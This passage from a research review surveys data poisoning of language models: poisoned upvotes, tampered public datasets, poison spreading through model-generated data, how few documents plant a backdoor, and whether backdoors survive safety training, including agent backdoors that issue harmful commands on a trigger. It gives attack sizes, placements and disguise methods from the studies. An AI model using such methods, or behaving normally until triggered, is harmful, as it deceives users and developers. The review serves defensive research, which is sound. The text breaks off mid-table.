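where f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. The number r(x, y) measures how much more likely the model has become to give answer y to question x since training began, and z₀ is a baseline. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the votes count. After an upvote, the loss falls as the answer becomes more likely. Whether the answer is true doesn't enter into it.

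An attacker who poisons a model through upvotes must first get it to say something false. Hillel and colleagues used questions that led the model to give true and false answers about equally often, and then upvoted the false ones. An upvote changes the model most when it is undecided, because a model that always gave the false answer would have little left to learn. In their experiments, the effects carried over to questions in different contexts. The poisoned models stated invented facts, repeated fake financial news and wrote insecure code.

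The tests used models with about 7 billion parameters and mixed simulated votes with an existing set of ordinary ratings. In one experiment, 10% of 2,000 training examples were poisoned. The attacker was first allowed to write the poisoned examples directly, to give an upper limit on the attack's effect. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open ones, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

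An attacker would need 200 votes to supply 10% of 2,000 examples, which one person could manage in a few days. A popular chatbot might collect millions of votes, and almost nobody could supply 10% of those. If the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for documents, a few hundred might be enough at any scale, but nobody has shown this for votes. The developer may also discard repetitive feedback or limit how much each account contributes, and the simulation didn't include a real company's checks.

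Poisoned content can also enter through public fine-tuning datasets, because developers often combine collections that other people have published. *Tulu-3*, one widely used example, has 939,343 questions with answers. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need almost four working years to read them all. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single organisation can realistically vet all the outside data and models it uses.

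The platforms that host shared material can also have security weaknesses. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz gained unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face, a popular hosting site. An attacker with similar access to a dataset could alter it after its maintainers had checked it, much as a new domain owner can replace an image.

### Training data written by other models

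Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. If one of those other models has been poisoned, the poison could pass to the new model even though the attacker never touched the new model's training data.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, found that ordinary poison rarely spreads this way. They poisoned a model, asked it normal questions and counted how many answers contained the planted content. The share was mostly well under 1%, even when the attack on the model had worked almost perfectly.

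Developers choose which questions to ask the poisoned model, and few of them concern the attacker's topic. Liang and colleagues examined millions of questions from public training sets and found that at most 0.24% were related to the topics they had poisoned. At that rate, a developer who asks 10,000 questions gives the model no more than about 24 opportunities to repeat what it learned from the poison. Adding more poison to the model doesn't create more of these opportunities, because it doesn't change the questions.

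Liang and colleagues then designed an attack to get around this. They inserted the planted sentence into ordinary answers about other things, instead of adding separate questions and answers about the topic. The model learned to add the sentence to unrelated replies. In these tests, around 100 of the first model's training examples (2%) were poisoned. The table gives the share of its answers to normal questions that contained the poison.

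| Planted content | Separate questions and answers | Inserted into ordinary answers | Inserted and disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile opinion of a politician | 0.2% | 85.6% | 23.0% |
| Wrong value for a mathematical constant | 0.2% | 62.4% | 14.5% |
| Recommendation of one company | 0.1% | 87.8% | 58.0% |

A model that criticised the same politician in 86% of its answers, whatever the question, would be easy to notice. The disguised version of the attack uses a language model to write linking text around the planted sentence so that the sentence fits in better. This version spreads less, but a developer who read even 20 answers would still probably see the poison several times. The attack is more dangerous where nobody reads the generated data before training on it.

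Liang and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one. The effect of ordinary poison dropped sharply after the first model, but inserted poison remained about as effective through five generations.

An attacker who publishes the generated dataset, and not just a poisoned model, doesn't depend on which questions a developer asks the model. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested this with data from models that had been given a hidden preference. One experiment trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on equal amounts of data from GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma 3. When a question allowed it to bring up the preferred subject, the trained model did so 44% of the time for the United Kingdom and for Catholicism, and 22% for Ronald Reagan. A comparison model never did. Mixing data from several sources therefore doesn't remove a preference that all of them share, though it might dilute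 one that comes from a single source.

Similar effects occur in distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In 2021 work cited in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), Ge and colleagues made a classifier's backdoor survive distillation by training a substitute student alongside the teacher and adjusting the backdoor until the student learned it too.

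## How many poisoned documents does a language model need?

Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors at a poison rate of 0.1% in models of several sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. In practice, developers give larger models more text. A common rule, Chinchilla scaling, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 20 times as many parameters gets about 20 times as much text. To poison a fixed share of it, an attacker would need about 20 times as much poisoned text.

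Extra clean text could dilute the poison, but larger models also learn more from each example, so it wasn't obvious that attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the training data. Souly and colleagues tested which effect is stronger by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training sets grew.

### The 250-document experiment

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through the training data, and they repeated every training run three times, for a total of 72 models.

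Each poison document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a run of random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests, so they couldn't have tested a backdoor that switches off refusals at that stage.

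Their measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability that a model assigns to the i-th of N tokens, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text.

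The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Perplexity rose by more than 200 even in the largest model, where the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

The timing of the backdoor supports the same conclusion. The poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, so two models each 60% of the way through had seen about the same number of them, although the larger model had read far more clean text. The backdoor took hold at similar points in large and small models, most consistently with 500 poisoned documents. The timing is useful evidence because the experiment tried only three quantities of poisoned documents. The success or failure of the runs alone could not rule out that the minimum number more than doubled between the smallest model and the largest.

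### Batches, order and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poison samples the model had trained on, and much less on the poison rate.

However, the number of poison samples needed here was not 250, and it rose with the share of each batch that was poisoned. A batch is the set of passages, here 1,024, that a model processes before each update to its parameters. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates that include poison, so packing many samples into one update wastes most of them. When they poisoned every passage in a batch, the backdoor took four batches, or about 4,100 samples, whether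 the model had already trained on 35,000 batches or on 142,000.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poison samples were needed to implant this backdoor. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language backdoor exceeded an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poison samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those samples made up at least 5% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

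A computer search for a formula to fit the GPT-3.5 results produced

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the number of training examples and k the number of poison samples. By this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poison samples needed for 80% success by about 17%, and another hundredfold increase raises it by about 9%. Many other formulas would fit the same data, as Souly and colleagues point out, so this one can't safely be used to extrapolate to much larger datasets.

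The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, mattered more than the amount of clean data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poison samples needed from 20 to 90.

The order of the data also mattered, and poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the fine-tuning set. Poison at the end also worked well if there were at least 100 samples, but failed when the learning rate fell steadily over the run, as it often does in practice. Poison at the beginning mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. An outside attacker usually can't choose the order, but a developer who shuffles the data spreads the poison evenly anyway.

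### What the experiment leaves open

The AI company Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding in its summary to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Gibberish is easy to learn and does little harm. A more complicated behaviour might need more documents, and Souly and colleagues didn't show that their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. The models they pretrained from scratch had at most 13 billion parameters and trained on at most about 40 tokens per parameter, although developers often train for much longer.

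The researchers also argued that access to the training data limits attackers more than the number of documents does. An attacker with no way into the data gains nothing from learning that 250 documents are enough, and one who owns a website that is certain to be included in the training set can easily add more pages.

Many attackers fall between these extremes, and for them the number of documents matters. Most of the comments that Graf and colleagues planted in stored web pages didn't survive curation, so attackers would need many more attempts for each additional document they have to get through. Larger training sets may make poisoning easier, since they include more pages that outsiders can write on while the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same.

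### Why the count might matter more than the rate

The likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Consider a very simple language model that predicts what follows a phrase by counting what followed it in the training set. An attacker plants k documents in which gibberish follows the trigger, and m clean documents also contain the trigger, followed by ordinary text. The model then predicts gibberish with probability

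k / (k + m)

The formula doesn't include the total size of the training set. If m is zero, the model always predicts gibberish after the trigger, even with a billion more clean documents.

Suppose instead that the attacker plants 250 documents containing a phrase people actually use, which also occurs in one in every million clean documents.

| Clean documents | Clean documents with the phrase | Predicted chance of gibberish |
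| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 10 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 20% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 2.4% |

To keep the attack equally strong, the attacker would have to add poison in proportion to the clean data, as the older assumption said.

This simple model would need only one poisoned document for a trigger that nobody else uses, but 100 weren't enough in the real experiment. A neural network learns in small steps and uses the same parameters for many phrases, so clean text that doesn't contain the trigger can still weaken what the network has learned about it.

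A rare trigger also keeps the backdoor from noticeably reducing accuracy. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), which studies classifiers of chemical compounds, proves this. If a clean classifier is changed only so that it gives the attacker's label to every input with the trigger, it can make new mistakes only on clean inputs that happen to contain the trigger and belong to a different class. If one clean input in a million fits that description, the error rate rises by at most one in a million, and ordinary training would gain almost no accuracy by undoing the change.

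### When one poison sample is enough

For some simpler models, a single poison sample is enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* for an attacker who hasn't seen the training data. Earlier proofs required either an attacker who knew all of the data or many more poison samples.

The easiest case is a dataset with a feature that the clean data never uses, such as a pixel that is black in every image. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It chooses class +1 if the total is zero or more, and class −1 otherwise. Training minimises

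½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x))

where w is the list of weights, y is the correct class of example x, and C controls how much mistakes count compared with keeping the weights small.

The attacker adds one example with the value r in the unused pixel, zero everywhere else, and the label +1. Since that pixel is zero in every clean example, its weight a appears in only two parts of the loss:

½a² + C max(0, 1 − ra)

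If r is greater than 1/√C, the minimum is at a = 1/r, so the poison example gets a score of exactly 1 no matter how many clean examples there are. All the other weights and the predictions on clean data are the same as they would have been without the poison.

The attacker triggers the backdoor by brightening the pixel in a new image. Adding Br to the pixel raises the score by B, which is enough to put any image in class +1 if clean images never score below −B.

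Real data may not have an unused feature. The attacker can then choose a random direction, which in data with many features will be nearly perpendicular to most of the clean examples. The length of the poison sample now has to exceed

½( nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C) )

where n is the number of training examples, R is the length of the longest clean one, and τ is an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the poison and any clean example. With R and C equal to 1 and τ equal to 0.1, a training set of 1,000 examples requires a poison sample of length 100, and a training set of 10,000 requires one of length 1,000. The attacker still needs only one sample, but it has to grow with the training set and would be easy to spot, like the value of 210 that shifted an average of 99 numbers.

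In practice, much shorter poison samples worked. Peinemann and colleagues tested seven datasets with up to 50,000 training examples, and on three of them the poison sample was no longer than the longest clean example. In all the classification tasks, the poisoned model assigned the attacker's label to every test input that contained the trigger.

The attacker must know the size of the training set, the learning algorithm and its settings, and the range of the inputs and outputs. The proof for neural networks also requires very wide layers and training that changes the initial weights only slightly. Peinemann and colleagues didn't try to hide the poison from a defender.

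This doesn't imply that one document could backdoor a large language model, because an attacker can't make a word a hundred times larger, and developers often cap the size of each update, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* did in its own training runs. But the language-model experiments and the proof both rely on a trigger that almost never appears in clean data.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers another partial explanation. Seddik and Seddik solved a small model exactly to find how strong a trigger must be at a given poison rate. If the model's internal features are fixed, cutting the poison rate to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times stronger. If the features adapt to the data during training, as they do in modern networks, the trigger must be only about three times stronger, because the model develops a feature that detects it.

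They present this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count, but it fits only loosely. Across the 43-fold range of poison rates in the 250-document experiment, their formula would still require the trigger to become about two and a half times as strong, and a phrase has no obvious strength that an attacker could increase. Their own experiments used synthetic data and small images.

### Tests of the constant count in 2026

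Later work mostly agrees that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to make hidden tool calls in 161 runs, each with between 25 and 3,181 poison samples. A run counted as a success if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poison samples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend across poison rates.

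| Experiment | Poison samples needed | Increase in clean data tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish, pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | More than 100, at most 250 | 43-fold |
| Switch to German, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo (Souly and colleagues) | 50 to 90 | 100-fold |
| Hidden tool calls, fine-tuning (*SilentCall*) | About 750 to 1,000 | 4-fold |

The last row is weaker evidence for a constant count than the number of runs suggests, because the amount of clean data varied little. Clean data also helped the attacker in these runs by teaching the model to behave normally without the trigger. When there was more poison than clean data, the calls were no longer well hidden.

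The choice of poison samples can matter as much as their number. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) changed only which examples carried the poison, keeping the model, clean data, trigger and poison count fixed. In three tests on Llama-3-8B, the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments pick these examples at random, so they may overestimate how many poisoned examples a careful attacker needs.

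Finding a good set is hard because there are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 examples from 900. Testing examples one at a time isn't enough, since two strong examples may have the same effect on the model. Muhamed and colleagues trained a small model on a few hundred trial runs to predict the success of whole sets, then tested only the most promising ones. This raised success by an average of 30 percentage points over the best methods that score examples separately. Hundreds of trial runs would be too expensive for large-scale pretraining, but predictions learned from small fine-tuning runs carried over to larger ones.

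The most direct challenge comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which tested whether poisoning could make agents run a malicious command, a harder task, and measured success after post-training. With 250 poison documents, the backdoor never worked in any of five runs. With 2,500, it worked at least once in 32 attempts on at most 1.4% of prompts.

The same number of poisoned documents also gave different results in different models. With 50,000 documents and a rare trigger, the figure was 0.6% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% for one with 1.7 billion and 0.8% for one with 4 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, though, and repeated runs of the largest model at a higher poison rate ranged from 3.8% to 20%. It's also unclear whether the failed backdoors were never learned or disappeared in post-training. These results rule out treating 250 documents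 as the number needed for every backdoor, but they don't refute a constant count for gibberish backdoors.

### General damage depends on the rate

The argument about rare triggers doesn't apply when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. In that case, clean text trains the model on the same predictions that the poison is meant to corrupt, so more clean text weakens the attack.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how this kind of damage grows with the poison rate ε. Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data minimises

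L(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_poison(θ)

Suppose the model has a single parameter θ, the clean loss is ½θ² and the poison loss is ½(θ − 1)². The clean data pulls θ towards 0 and the poison pulls it towards 1. Setting the derivative of the mixture to zero gives

(1 − ε)θ + ε(θ − 1) = 0, so θ = ε

The clean loss therefore rises from 0 to ½ε², and doubling the poison rate quadruples the damage.

The same holds for more complicated models, as long as the losses are smooth and training ends at a well-defined minimum. A small poison rate ε shifts the parameters in proportion to ε. Because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, the damage grows with the square of that shift, and so with ε². For a fixed number of poison documents, ten times as much clean data would cut the poison rate to about a tenth and the damage to about a hundredth.

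Real language models didn't follow this rule. Halder and colleagues trained matched pairs of poisoned and clean models and measured how much poisoning raised perplexity on clean text. The increase was roughly proportional to εᵃ, but the exponent a wasn't a whole number, and it varied with model size and training length. It started near 1, then fell during training in smaller models and rose in larger ones. With an exponent of 1, cutting the poison rate to a tenth removes only 90% of the damage, while the smooth theory predicts 99%.

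Their proposed explanation is that training stops before it reaches the minimum. In some directions the loss is so nearly flat that training takes a very long time to settle the parameters. As the training time T grows, the remaining error on clean data shrinks in proportion to T^(−β), while the influence of the poison in these flat directions grows in proportion to T^γ. Away from the minimum the clean loss has a slope, so a small shift now changes it in proportion to ε. Leaving out constants, the damage includes

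ε T^(γ−β) + ½ε² T^(2γ)

The two terms are about equal when T is near ε^(−1/(β+γ)). Substituting this value for T makes both proportional to εᵃ, with

a = 2β/(β + γ)

If β is 2 and γ is 1, for example, the exponent is 4/3.

Halder and colleagues found many nearly flat directions in a 168-million-parameter model. But the explanation also requires training to stop near the point where the two terms balance, which they assume but do not show. They also used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, and they caution that the pattern may not hold at very low rates. It would therefore be unsafe to use their exponents to estimate how much general damage 250 documents would do.

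A simplified model with an exact solution helps connect general damage to backdoors. When each feature appears in only a few training examples, one poison sample can outweigh the clean examples of that feature, and the total damage depends on how many features the poison reaches. When each feature appears in many examples, the clean data dilutes the poison everywhere. A backdoor trigger is close to the extreme case of a rare feature, because almost no clean examples contain it.

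## Does poisoning survive later training, and what behaviour can it plant?

Before releasing a chatbot or an agent, the developer trains the pretrained model further on example answers (instruction tuning) and usually on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference training). Someone who plants text on the web controls neither stage, so the planted behaviour has to survive both to reach users.

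Later training can erase a planted behaviour by teaching the opposite. For example, safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which works against a backdoor meant to make it comply. Later training also changes parameters that many behaviours share, so a planted behaviour can fade even if the clean examples are unrelated to it. But clean examples almost never contain a rare trigger, so they don't directly correct what the model does when the trigger appears.

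A backdoor can seem to disappear while part of it remains. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a score. After poisoned training, harmful requests score 0 and the trigger adds 4, so the model answers 50% of them without the trigger and 98% with it. Safety training on requests without the trigger then lowers the basic score to −6, but the trigger still adds 4. The model now answers 0.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 12% with it, down from 98%.

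### Poisoned instruction data

Researchers first studied these attacks on instruction data because training a large model from scratch was too expensive. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues tried to make a model treat any text mentioning a chosen name as positive. They fine-tuned versions of T5, an older Google model, on ten classification datasets with about 500 examples each, and added poisoned examples to five of the datasets.

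To choose the poison, they started from a linear classifier that counts words. Training it on a text labeled positive raises the weight of the name in proportion to

n / (1 + eˢ)

where n is the number of times the name occurs and s is the score the classifier currently gives the text. A text that already looks positive, with a score of 3, has an effect of 0.05 per mention. A text that looks negative, with a score of −3, has an effect of 0.95. The most effective poison is therefore a hostile text that repeats the name and carries the label "positive".

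With 100 such examples, about 2% of the data, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned the name. These texts came from 13 tasks that weren't in the training data, including product reviews and hate speech. When every poison example had a correct label, the error rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. Accuracy on other texts did not change.

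A second attack made models fail at almost any task when the name appeared. Scores on unseen tasks fell by 39 points on average, and the typical answer shrank to about two characters. Wan and colleagues had to spread the poison over many kinds of tasks to get this effect. When they put all 756 poison examples into two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model given the same altered questions.

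These models had no preference training afterwards. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) added that stage in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, using four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their instruction data included 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. They added a trigger to 90 of these requests (2%) and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. The models then complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training cut this to nearly zero at every model size.

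However, Sanderson and colleagues found that they could easily revive the backdoor by also poisoning the preference data. They swapped the better and worse answers wherever the same trigger appeared. In the smallest model, with about 22 poisoned instruction examples, swapping 1% of the comparisons was enough for a success rate near 100%. Without the poisoned instruction examples, it took 2%.

The two attacks depended on each other even more in a preference-training method that first trains a separate model to score answers. Swapping 5% of the comparisons had little effect by itself, but it restored a backdoor planted through the instruction data. In the earlier example, suppose poisoned preference data makes the trigger add another 3. This alone raises the score from −6 to −3, and the model answers 5% of harmful requests. With the 4 that the trigger already adds, the score reaches 1 and the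 model answers 73%.

A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore conclude that both attacks are harmless. But an attacker would have to get access to both datasets, which is much harder than publishing content on the public web.

### Which pretraining attacks lasted

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in pretrained models. The backdoors could persist through further training on example answers, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems. This only approximated web poisoning, because the researchers used large amounts of malicious data at a stage that outsiders normally can't reach.

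Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, directly tested the poisoning of pretraining data. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. The poison aimed to plant one of four behaviours in each model. They then applied clean instruction tuning and preference training.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after clean post-training |
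| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating confidential instructions | Yes | In all but the smallest model, leaked more than a hand-written attack did from clean models |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the planted choice |

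The gibberish backdoor also lasted at a poison rate of 0.001%. Zhang and colleagues didn't look for the lowest workable rate for the other three.

Safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests, as expected if later training mainly removes what it directly trains against. But the trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. The attack's failure is therefore weak evidence that safety training would protect a more capable model.

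The false beliefs covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as which of two rivers is longer. The researchers tested them by giving a model two prewritten answers and checking which one it assigned a higher probability. This test can detect shifts too small to change what the model would normally write. Such a shift can still reach many people, because anyone who asks about the topic is exposed to it.

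### False medical claims

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues studied the effects of planting medical falsehoods in training data. They used the Pile, a public training set in which about 4.5% of documents referred to their 60 chosen medical topics. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that they had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material on one medical field. The resulting models made more false claims about the targeted topics and also gave more harmful answers about medical subjects that the poison hadn't covered.

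When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the model's answers contained false information. The poison didn't cause all of these errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the increase in harmful answers as 4.8%. According to TechSpot, neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompts fixed the problem.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks, which NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, calls unexpected. One likely reason is that a benchmark averages over many topics. If 20 of 1,000 exam questions are about the poisoned topics, and the poison makes the model get four more of them wrong, its score falls by 0.4 percentage points. Chance alone could easily change the score by a full point.

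This can't be the whole explanation, because the harm spread to other medical subjects. The test format probably matters too. Medical benchmarks mostly use multiple-choice questions, and a model can pick the right option but still add a dangerous claim when it writes an answer in its own words.

### Planted brand preferences

Graf and colleagues, who had estimated how many poisoned comments reach a training set, also trained models to test the effect of such comments. They trained each model on text that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with biased answers, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing.

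They trained models of five sizes at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, then instruction-tuned them on clean data. Like Zhang and colleagues, they measured which of two answers a model gave the higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference, and clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how much higher models poisoned at the 0.1% rate scored than clean models of the same size.

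| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Share of the effect retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

All the models picked up the preference about equally well in pretraining, but the larger ones lost more of it afterwards. The poison rate also stopped mattering much. In the largest model, the lowest and highest rates produced shifts of 11.2 and 19.0 points after pretraining, but 2.3 and 2.6 points after instruction tuning. Differences this small may be noise, since each score is based on 60 test questions.

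Graf and colleagues also tried the poison without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", so that it read more like an ordinary comment. This version worked about as well in pretraining, but no effect remained in the largest model after instruction tuning (−0.3 points). This format would be the hardest for a filter to recognise, but it also lasted least well in larger models.

### Agents that carry out a planted action

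*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent issue a harmful command whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by writing commands, using clean instruction tuning, preference training, and practice on tasks that a program could check.

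One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The researchers gave the agent each test request 32 times and counted an attack as successful if the harmful command appeared at least once. If the chance of success is p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success is

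1 − (1 − p)³²

so a command that appears in 1% of tries has a 28% chance of appearing at least once in 32, and one that appears in 10% of tries has a 97% chance. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary text, single try | Ordinary text, at least once in 32 | Range across runs, at least once in 32 | Rare string, at least once in 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
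| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 10.5% |

The 32-try measure is useful for estimating the overall danger, because an attacker who reaches many users may need only one success. The single-try figure is more relevant to one user making one request. Comparing the two also shows that success varied a lot between requests and training runs. If every request to the middle-sized model had had the same 10.9% chance of producing the command, about 97% of them would have produced it at least once in 32 tries, but only 51.9% did.

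Instruction tuning made the planted action more common. In the largest model, the 32-try success rate with ordinary text averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after instruction tuning. The model had already learned the association from the poison, and clean training then taught it the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Later stages barely changed the rate, which was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end.

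Those later stages were a mild test, though. The preference training used 9,369 comparisons about safety, or about 220 updates at a fortieth of the peak learning rate used for instruction tuning, and the final stage used 200 tasks. Longer training, or training on requests closer to those that set off the backdoor, might have removed more of it.

Documents that stated the planted association in ordinary prose led to the 92.7% rate, while example conversations that showed an agent carrying out the action led to only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that the prose taught the model the association as a fact it could apply in new situations, whereas the conversations taught a response that clean conversations could overwrite, but their experiments don't test this directly. The backdoor also worked just as often with variants of the ordinary trigger that weren't in the poison, so the model had learned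 more than a list of exact strings.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of tries. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After all the training, they got the first word right 67.2% of the time on a command-writing test, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

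These agents were weak by current standards. Only 11.5% of the largest models' commands matched the reference answer exactly, and the tests required a single reply rather than a long session of work. The researchers checked whether the harmful command appeared in the agents' output but did not run it, although another model judged that nearly all of these commands would have worked.

### Are larger models more vulnerable?

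The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of the two trends holds for the much larger models that companies sell.

| | Brand preferences | Agent backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted behaviour | Favouring one company, with no trigger | Issuing a fixed command after a trigger |
| Model sizes | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Training text | About 40 tokens per parameter | 100 billion tokens for every size |
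| Poison | 40 short texts per pair, repeated | About 500,000 different documents |
| Post-training | Chat and safety examples | Chat, safety and command-line examples, then two further stages |
| Measure | Which of two answers is more probable | At least one success in 32 tries |

The measure of success can't explain the agent result by itself, because single-try success also rose with model size. The choice between prose and example conversations doesn't explain it either. With ordinary text as the trigger, the example conversations worked on no requests in the smallest model and 3.2% in the largest, so success still rose with size but was much lower.

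Post-training is a more plausible explanation. Command-line training gave the agents the skill to carry out the planted action, and larger models may have been better at combining that skill with the poison. The brand preference needed no new skill, so instruction tuning could only leave it unchanged or weaken it. The variety of the poison may also have mattered. At the highest rate, the largest model of Graf and colleagues must have trained on each of the 40 poisoned texts roughly 26,000 times, assuming about 50 tokens per text. A model can almost memorise such texts without forming a lasting general preference. Wan and colleagues had already found that poison spread over more tasks had a stronger effect on new tasks.

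Larger models can be more or less vulnerable than smaller ones, depending on the planted behaviour. Wan and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters was more than twice as likely as one with 770 million to treat the chosen name as positive. But the attack meant to ruin every task lowered the 770-million model's performance by 36.9 points and the 11-billion model's by only 25.0. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their instructions, but saw no clear effect of size on the other three behaviours.

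That last result also makes it risky to assume that planted preferences vanish in large models. The preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted lasted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they used only about a million poison tokens per comparison if they divided the poison evenly. Graf and colleagues' largest model kept very little of the effect despite 52 million poison tokens for a single pair of companies, so more poison evidently didn't guarantee a more lasting preference.

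*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* predicts that the largest commercial models will be at least as vulnerable as those it tested. This prediction extrapolates from only three model sizes, and results varied widely between training runs. A better test would plant both behaviours in the same series of models and give them all the same post-training.

### How much poison these results required

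Poison rates can make these experiments look more alike than they are, because the training sets differed so much in size.

| Experiment | Poison rate | Poison tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brand preferences, smallest model | 0.1% | 2.6 million |
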